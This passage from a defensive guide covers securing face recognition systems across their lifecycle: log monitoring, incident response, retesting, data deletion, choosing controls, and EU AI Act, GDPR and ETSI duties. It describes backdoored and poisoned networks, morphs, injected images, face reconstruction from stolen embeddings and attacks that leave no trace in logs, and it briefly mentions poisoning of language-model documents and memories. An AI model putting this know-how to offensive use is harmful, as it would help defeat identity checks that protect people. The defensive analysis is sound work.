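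In normal use, a 1:1 system never compares a face with those stored under other identities, so the operator has to run a separate search from time to time to find one face under several identities. As at enrolment, this search also finds twins. All 24 false matches at the BEZ threshold came from two pairs of identical twins.

Site-wide totals can hide an attack. Suppose a site checks 10,000 people a day and its PAD network wrongly flags 3% of them. The daily total is about 300, and chance makes it vary by about 17, so 20 attempts by an attacker would not stand out. If the site has 50 equally busy cameras, each flags about six people a day, and 20 more at one camera would be obvious.

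According to AI News, the European standard EN 304 223 requires operators to analyse logs for gradual changes in behaviour that could indicate a security breach. They should compare current scores with those from the acceptance test, because a comparison with last week's scores would miss a slow decline.

### Attacks that leave no trace

Some successful attacks look like ordinary entries in these logs. A single use of a backdoor trigger, a good mask that the PAD network accepts, or a convincing injected image may produce a high matcher score and a normal PAD score. A morph can also give both its contributors ordinary passing scores, especially when a poor camera lowers everyone else's.

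Other attacks happen outside the system. An attacker who optimises a pattern on a public copy of the extractor sends the system no unusual queries. A thief who has copied the references can reconstruct faces on another computer, and only the database's own access log might show the copying. Training data poisoned at the supplier leaves nothing in the operator's logs until someone uses the trigger. An insider may also delete log entries, so the system should send its logs immediately to a separate server that the system's administrators can't change.

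Operators therefore need evidence from other sources, such as complaints, door-card records or signs that one person entered two buildings at once. Staff can also compare a small random sample of accepted images with the enrolment photos. But if one entry in 10,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including a fraudulent one.

Data protection law limits how many images are available for such checks. The GDPR allows an operator to keep personal data only for as long as a stated purpose requires. Apple discards images from normal use as soon as the phone has calculated their embeddings, which protects the owner but leaves investigators no images to examine. Logged embeddings need as much protection as stored references.

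Scores without images can show that something changed, but often not whose face was in front of the camera. A reasonable compromise is to keep scores and version numbers for months, but images only for suspicious attempts and only for a few days or weeks. The operator should set these periods with its data protection officer. The BEZ stores its records under numbers instead of names, and only BSI's data protection officer can connect the two. An access control system could work the same way, with a second office revealing the name only after staff have confirmed an alarm.

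### Responding at the right stage

When an alarm seems genuine, the operator should first stop automatic updates and block the affected accounts. It should then save copies of the references, logs and model files before repairing anything, because a repair can destroy the evidence. The next step depends on where the fault is.

| Finding | Probable fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most people's scores fall after a camera change | Capture conditions | Correct the camera; set a new threshold if the scores remain different |
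| A few identities have low scores, two different faces or a suspicious series of updates | References | Restore earlier references or re-enrol these people under supervision |
| Errors or successful attacks increase right after a software update | New model or settings | Return to the earlier version |
| A new kind of fake gets past PAD | Gap in the PAD training data | Add a manual check, then retrain on verified examples |
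| Different people match when they wear the same object | Backdoor or a natural weakness in the extractor | Ban the object, replace the model or retrain it on checked data |

Changing the match threshold is the quickest update and the easiest to misuse. Raising it does little against a poisoned reference, because the attacker's face may match that reference very well. Lowering it in response to complaints about false rejections makes the system more likely to accept any impostor.

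To restore a reference, the operator needs its earlier versions and the date of the first suspicious update. Everything added after that date is doubtful, including the owner's own samples. If the enrolment itself was false, no earlier version is safe and the person has to enrol again.

An operator who returns to an earlier extractor also needs the references created with it, because embeddings from two extractors are not comparable. The operator should therefore keep the old model and its references until the new one has proved reliable. Rolling back works only if the update introduced the fault. An earlier version from the same supplier may contain the same backdoor, in which case the operator needs a model from another source or one retrained on checked data.

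If the operator deletes the reference of an insider who enrolled with a trigger, the backdoor remains in the network, and another accomplice can enrol with the same trigger.

Replacing the model does not correct a false reference, because the new extractor calculates its embedding from the same false photo. It does remove any samples added after enrolment, whether genuine or poisoned, if the system stores only the enrolment images and rebuilds the reference from them. Help Net Security's *How Apple’s Face ID works, learns, and protects* reports that the iPhone X could run its stored enrolment images through an updated network so that the owner didn't have to enrol again.

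### Testing again after each change

Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* says operators are expected to treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security measures. The standard itself, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers AI in general, so the operator must decide how to apply this to face recognition.

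After changing the threshold, the operator can recalculate the error rates and the success rates of earlier attacks from stored test scores. A new camera requires new pictures of real people and new PAD tests. A new extractor also requires new pictures and PAD tests, as well as a new threshold and a check of all converted references. Schulz and colleagues had to calculate a separate threshold for each algorithm they compared, so an operator can't reuse the old threshold with a new extractor.

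A retrained PAD network needs to be tested with old attack objects as well as the new one, because it may be worse than the previous version at detecting the old ones. The operator should keep the objects from the acceptance test and stay in contact with volunteers who are willing to return.

The fairest way to compare the old and new versions is to run both on the same images. Suppose the old version rejects 200 of 10,000 genuine attempts and the new one rejects 230. If each version were tested on a separate group of images, the difference could easily be due to chance. With the same images, the operator can look only at the attempts where the versions disagree. If the new version rejects 60 that the old one accepted and accepts 30 that the old one rejected, chance is an unlikely explanation, as long as the attempts come from many different people.

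The new version can run beside the old one for a few weeks without opening any doors. This reveals problems that arise with real lighting and real users. Few or no attacks will probably occur in that time, so the operator still has to stage some to test how the new version handles them.

### Deleting references, images and old models

Operators should delete a person's face reference when that person leaves, without waiting to retire the whole system. Otherwise, a former employee may still get in, and every search includes one more identity that a stranger could match.

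When the operator retires the whole system, it should first disconnect the old readers and revoke their access, so that a forgotten reader doesn't keep accepting old references. It can then delete the references, enrolment images, logged images and embeddings, including the copies in backups and test systems. At the BEZ, volunteers who ask for deletion can have their data removed from the backups too. If a backup is encrypted, destroying every copy of its key makes the data unreadable, even if the operator can't erase the storage medium.

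Face images, like leaked references, stay useful to a thief for years. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) notes that newer recognition methods also work on older pictures, so a thief can use a better feature extractor than the operator had.

The models need secure disposal too. An old server is particularly dangerous if it holds both the embeddings and the extractor that produced them, because a thief needs both to reconstruct faces. A model may also contain traces of its training faces. AI News says that such data can leak through discarded hardware and forgotten cloud instances, and that the standard requires organisations to involve the people responsible for the data when disposing of it. But if the extractor is public, deleting the operator's copy does not make a leaked database safe, because anyone can still get the extractor elsewhere.

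After the shutdown, the operator may still need test reports, hashes of the model files and a list of deletions to answer questions about an incident. These records contain no faces. A hash can identify a model that later turns out to have a backdoor, but nobody can examine the backdoor without the weights. If an investigation is still open, the operator should keep the model and the relevant data offline, name a person responsible for them and set a date for deleting them.

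## Deciding which controls go at which stage, and who is responsible

Few operators can afford every control, and some attacks are easiest to stop at a stage that someone else is responsible for. An operator can set priorities by breaking each attack into steps and finding the one that is cheapest to block.

### Finding the step to block

1. Write down what the attacker wants, such as entering as Alice or staying off the results of a watchlist search.
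2. List every step that has to succeed, including steps outside the system, such as getting a copy of Alice's passport.
3. Note the lifecycle stage of each step and who controls it.
4. Find a control for each step and estimate its yearly cost, including the staff time for false alarms.
5. Choose the cheapest control that its owner can enforce without relying on anyone else's word.
6. Assume the attacker knows about this control, and look for another way to the same aim.

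An All-to-One backdoor needs a poisoned network, an insider who enrols with the trigger, and an attacker who shows the trigger to the camera. Preventing any one of these stops the attack. The operator can't tell from the weights whether the network is clean, and checking for triggers at the camera means checking every person at every entry. If 2,000 employees each enter 400 times a year, that is 800,000 checks. At enrolment, staff need to look closely at each of the 2,000 faces only once, and asking people to uncover their faces takes almost no effort.

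Step 6 shows the limits of this rule. A One-to-One backdoor works without an insider, and staff may not notice a trigger made of make-up, so the operator still needs the supplier's training records. Le Roux and colleagues suggest research into detecting poisoned embeddings, which could also give operators a technical check at enrolment.

An attacker prepares a presentation attack outside the system, so it can be stopped only during operation. Better training data and tests help only by improving presentation attack detection (PAD). If PAD isn't good enough, the operator has to add another control at that stage, such as a guard or a PIN.

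The table applies the procedure to five other attacks.

| Attack | Steps that all have to succeed | Control to consider first | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morph in a passport | Submit a blended photo, receive the passport, let the second person travel on it | Photo taken under supervision | Passport office |
| Injected video | Obtain identity data and a picture of the victim, replace the camera image, use the account | Reading the document's chip | Bank |
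| Replaced reference | Gain write access, store another face, pass the matcher | Signature check before each comparison | Operator |
| Reference moved by automatic updates | Pass with a disguise, have the system store it, repeat | Limit on the total movement | Operator or device manufacturer |
| Face rebuilt from an embedding | Copy the database, run the extractor, get the image into the system | Encryption with the key kept elsewhere | Operator |

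The passport office can stop morphed photos most cheaply, but the border authority has to deal with those that get through. When one organisation pays for a control and another benefits, a law or contract usually has to require the control.

A control can be useful even if it only slows an attacker down. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on adversarial examples, argues that defences should hamper the attacker at every step and give the defender time to react. It also objects that assuming an adaptive attacker often stops defenders exploiting the attacker's weaknesses, such as preparations that are easy to spot. This is a fair point about live systems. The forehead patch designed against ArcFace took at least 10,000 queries, which a limit of five attempts would prevent. The limit doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a public copy of the extractor.

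### What several layers are worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that three controls miss 50%, 20% and 30% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

If every attack that fools the best control also fools the other two, 20% get through instead. The truth is usually somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of attacks come from experts who get past everything. For the three overall miss rates to stay the same, the controls must miss about 44%, 11% and 22% of the remaining attacks. If they fail independently on those, the total is

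0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.11 × 0.22 = 0.11, or 11%

That is almost four times the first result, although each control looks exactly as good as before when tested alone.

In tests by Le Roux and colleagues, one compromised detector produced crooked faces that misled a PAD network and a matcher, neither of which had been tampered with.

To avoid assuming independence, testers can measure each control only on the attacks that got past the previous ones:

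share that gets through = (share missed by 1) × (share of those missed by 2) × (share of those missed by 3)

Controls are more likely to fail together if they share a supplier, training data, an input image or an administrator. Le Roux and colleagues did not test systems with two or more backdoored networks. They consider such an attack possible but harder, because the attacker may have to compromise several suppliers. If an operator buys all three networks from one supplier, the attacker needs to compromise only that supplier. A liveness check and a signature check on a passport chip have little in common, so they make a better pair than two detectors that examine the same image.

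The multiplication also applies only to controls on the same route. If a bank's app lets 3% of attacks through and its web page lets 20% through, attackers will use the web page.

Adding more layers can also waste money. Suppose an operator expects attacks to cause 200,000 euros of damage a year. Control A costs 20,000 euros and stops half of them, which saves 100,000. Control B costs 100,000 euros and stops 80%, so it would be worth buying on its own. But once A is in place, only 100,000 euros of damage remains, and B would prevent at most about 80,000 if the two fail independently, which is less than its cost. Each layer also rejects some additional genuine users.

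### Three deployments compared

The same attack can matter a great deal in one place and hardly at all in another. For phones, the table lists the manufacturer as the operator because the owner can't change how the system works.

| | Unlocking a phone | Automated border gate | Opening an account remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages the operator controls | Nearly all, including training | Testing, operation, updating | Testing, updating, and the server's part of enrolment and operation |
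| What others control | Enrolment, by the owner | Enrolment, by the passport office; data and training, by suppliers | Camera, device and document, by the applicant; data and training, by suppliers |
| Most important attacks | Photo or mask used by a thief | Morph; lookalike with a borrowed passport | Injected images; forged or copied documents |
| First spending | Depth or infrared sensor with good PAD | Morph check with a live image; staff to investigate alarms | Chip reading; payment limits; then injection detection |

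**Unlocking a phone.** An All-to-One backdoor in the extractor is of little use to a thief, because the owner is normally the only person enrolled and won't help. If the references stay on the phones, there is no central database to steal. At a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger who finds the phone has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of unlocking it in five attempts. The main danger is therefore a thief with an imitation of the owner's face, so effort is best spent on the sensor and PAD. The passcode needs protection too, because it also unlocks the phone. The manufacturer must still secure the training of its models, because one update could put a backdoored PAD network on millions of phones.

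At an automated border gate, the authority owns the camera and can post a guard beside it, which makes crude masks and printed photos less of a threat. It has much less influence over the reference photo, which may come from a passport that another country issued nearly ten years ago. Checking the chip's signature is essential but doesn't detect a morph. The authority should therefore spend first on comparing the chip photo with a live image, and on staff. If 20,000 travellers use the gates each day and the morph detector wrongly flags 1% of them, officers have to examine 200 people, which takes ten hours of work a day at three minutes each. Supervised passport photos may be better value for the country's own citizens, but they don't help with foreign passports.

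To steal money by remotely opening an account in someone else's name, an attacker needs the victim's identity data, a picture of the victim, a way to get the picture into the system and a way to take money out. The bank can't keep faces secret, and the attacker may control the device, but the bank can require a reading of the document's chip and limit payments from new accounts. These controls don't depend on recognising a deepfake, so they should come first. Injection detection and device attestation come next, because a stolen passport still has a working chip, so the bank must also compare its photo with the applicant. Applicants whose document or phone doesn't support chip reading need an equally strict alternative, such as a visit to a branch.

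### Dividing the work between suppliers and operator

Responsibility for a control should lie with the party that can carry it out. The other parties often can't see this being done, so the contract should also specify what evidence the responsible party must provide.

| Party | What it is best placed to do | Evidence it should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Record where images came from and protect them from changes | Signed list of sources, dates, hashes and deletions |
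| Model supplier | Control the training and everyone with access to it | Signed weights, training record, error rates for each group |
| Integrator | Combine the components, choose the thresholds and secure the connections | Attack tests of the complete system in its final configuration |
| Operator | Supervise enrolment, protect references, watch the logs and respond to incidents | Incident reports and examples of new attacks |

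Gaps in responsibility appear where more than one party could do the same job. For example, the model supplier may recommend a match threshold, the integrator may set it and the operator may lower it after complaints. The contract should name one person who approves every change, and specify who repeats the tests and who pays for them.

ETSI's EN 304 223 uses slightly different roles. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of data, developers create or adapt models and systems, and system operators deploy and maintain them. One organisation can have several roles. An operator that retrains a PAD network on its own pictures also becomes a developer, and may take on the duties of a provider under the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the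 "deployer", and "operator" is a broader term that covers providers, deployers, importers and others.

Operators can cite some of the standard's requirements in negotiations. Developers who can't resolve a security threat must tell operators about it. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other controls.

### Which uses count as high-risk

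The AI Act sets its strictest technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its fifth paragraph covers poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

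These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that involve biometrics, and the later one is for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws.

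Annex III includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, as when a camera searches a crowd for people on a watchlist. It also includes systems that infer sensitive characteristics or emotions from faces. It excludes verification systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

Unlocking a phone, comparing a bank customer's selfie with a passport, and comparing travellers only with their own passports at a border gate are therefore normally not high-risk uses. A gate that also searches a database for the traveller's face is probably high-risk, because Annex III separately lists systems that recognise or identify people at borders, with an exception for checking travel documents. The case of a bank that searches for duplicate faces among its customers is less clear. The purpose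 is no longer only verification, but the applicant takes an active part, so the search may not count as "remote". The bank should get legal advice before relying on either reading.

### What the rules ask for at each stage

The GDPR applies to face recognition whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. It does not cover purely private use or areas with their own rules, such as policing. It gives special protection to biometric data used to identify a person, so an organisation that processes such data needs an exception, such as explicit consent, as well as a legal basis. EN 304 223 is a voluntary standard. The table lists the main points of each.

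| Stage | AI Act, for high-risk systems | GDPR | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Document the origin of the data and examine it for bias | Legal basis and an exception for biometric data | Document how and where developers got public data |
| Training | Protect against poisoned data and components | Use no more personal data than necessary | Separate the development environment; publish hashes of components supplied to others |
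| Testing | Measure and declare accuracy; assess conformity before sale or use | The same rules for test volunteers' data | Test before release and again before deployment |
| Enrolment | No separate rules; deployers follow the instructions for use | Inform people; assess the impact if the risk is high | Explain how the system uses and stores people's data |
| Operation | Keep logs and provide human oversight | Appropriate security; report most breaches within 72 hours | Keep logs; test incident and recovery plans |
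| Updating or retirement | Monitor performance; repeat the assessment after a substantial change | Delete data that is no longer needed | Announce model updates; involve data custodians in secure deletion |

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) argues that regulation and good engineering now depend on the same infrastructure, such as records of origin and continuous monitoring. This is only partly true for face recognition, because the AI Act leaves most verification systems outside its high-risk rules. Masks, morphs and injected images threaten these systems as much as those the rules cover.

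For remote biometric identification, the Act requires the logs to show when the system was in use, which reference database it searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. Two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. Deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The deployer of a watchlist system may therefore not be allowed to delete all images after a few weeks, which is reasonable for a system at an office door.

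In ETSI's EN 304 223, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The standard requires system operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them, although AI News describes the analysis as a requirement. It also only recommends that developers test major updates, such as a new model. An operator who wants a supplier to analyse logs or test updates should write that into the contract.

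### The missing harmonised standard

A harmonised standard turns the AI Act's general wording into more specific requirements. Once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. ETSI's EN 304 223 doesn't have this status, and the Estonian standards catalogue doesn't link it to any EU directive or regulation.

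The candidate standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). It was still a draft in mid-2026: DIN, the German standards body, accepted comments until 15 July, and CEN lists a formal vote as a later step. Providers of remote biometric identification systems can choose an internal assessment only with applicable harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, they need an outside body to assess the systems.

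The draft includes testing for resistance to poisoning, which the established certification schemes for face recognition lack. But if a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers can use another measure and justify it in their documentation. The draft also covers only risks specific to AI, and its chapter headings don't mention masks, morphs or injected camera images, so a buyer will still need the biometric tests.

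### AI systems without enrolment

BSI points out that poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples also affect AI models used for other purposes. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023; revised journal version 2026) sorts defences for image classifiers by lifecycle stage. Before training, the defender can change the data and the model's design, and during training, the defender can change the whole procedure. After training, the defender has only a model that may contain a backdoor and perhaps a small clean dataset. Once the model is in use, the defender controls only its inputs. The defender has fewer options after training, which is a reason to check data and training early in any AI system.

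The survey also covers weight attacks, in which someone changes the numbers in a model already installed on a device. Regular checks against a stored fingerprint of the model can reveal such changes, whether the model runs on a phone, at a border gate or in a system without enrolment.

A classifier for road signs has no references, so morphs, stolen embeddings and duplicate enrolments don't arise. But a backdoor attack on it needs only a poisoned model and a trigger, since no insider has to enrol. Without enrolment, the easiest control against an All-to-One backdoor is unavailable, so checks on training and inputs matter more. Adversarial training can't replace these checks, because it may be ineffective against backdoors planted through data, as Wu and colleagues note.

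*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) examines two attacks on a system that classifies sounds: changed labels and a backdoor. Monitoring overall accuracy detects neither, and checking the accuracy of each class detects only changed labels. The paper states that no single control catches both, but its table lists signed pipeline files and hashes of the processed recordings as doing so. As with face datasets, these controls would miss poison added before the hashes or signatures were made.

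Controls based on hashes, signatures and access rights carry over most easily to other systems, because they don't depend on what the data shows. Defences that look for patterns inside a network need new tests. *TimeGuard* (2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated backdoor defences mainly on classification and images, and have hardly explored them for time series, such as sensor readings.

Monitoring has the same limitation in other systems as in face recognition. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026) reports that monitoring of the running system is the largest group of methods in its review, but warns that such monitoring can't fully show whether earlier stages were sound. Poisoned data may have shaped the monitor's baseline for normal behaviour.

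Chatbots and other language models have no enrolment, but many use searchable documents or stored memories of earlier conversations, much as face recognition uses a reference database. Anyone who can change these documents or memories can influence the output without touching the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats the word "poisoning" as too vague on its own, since an attacker might poison training data, searchable documents, memories, tool descriptions or monitoring logs. Each of these has a different owner and needs its own control.
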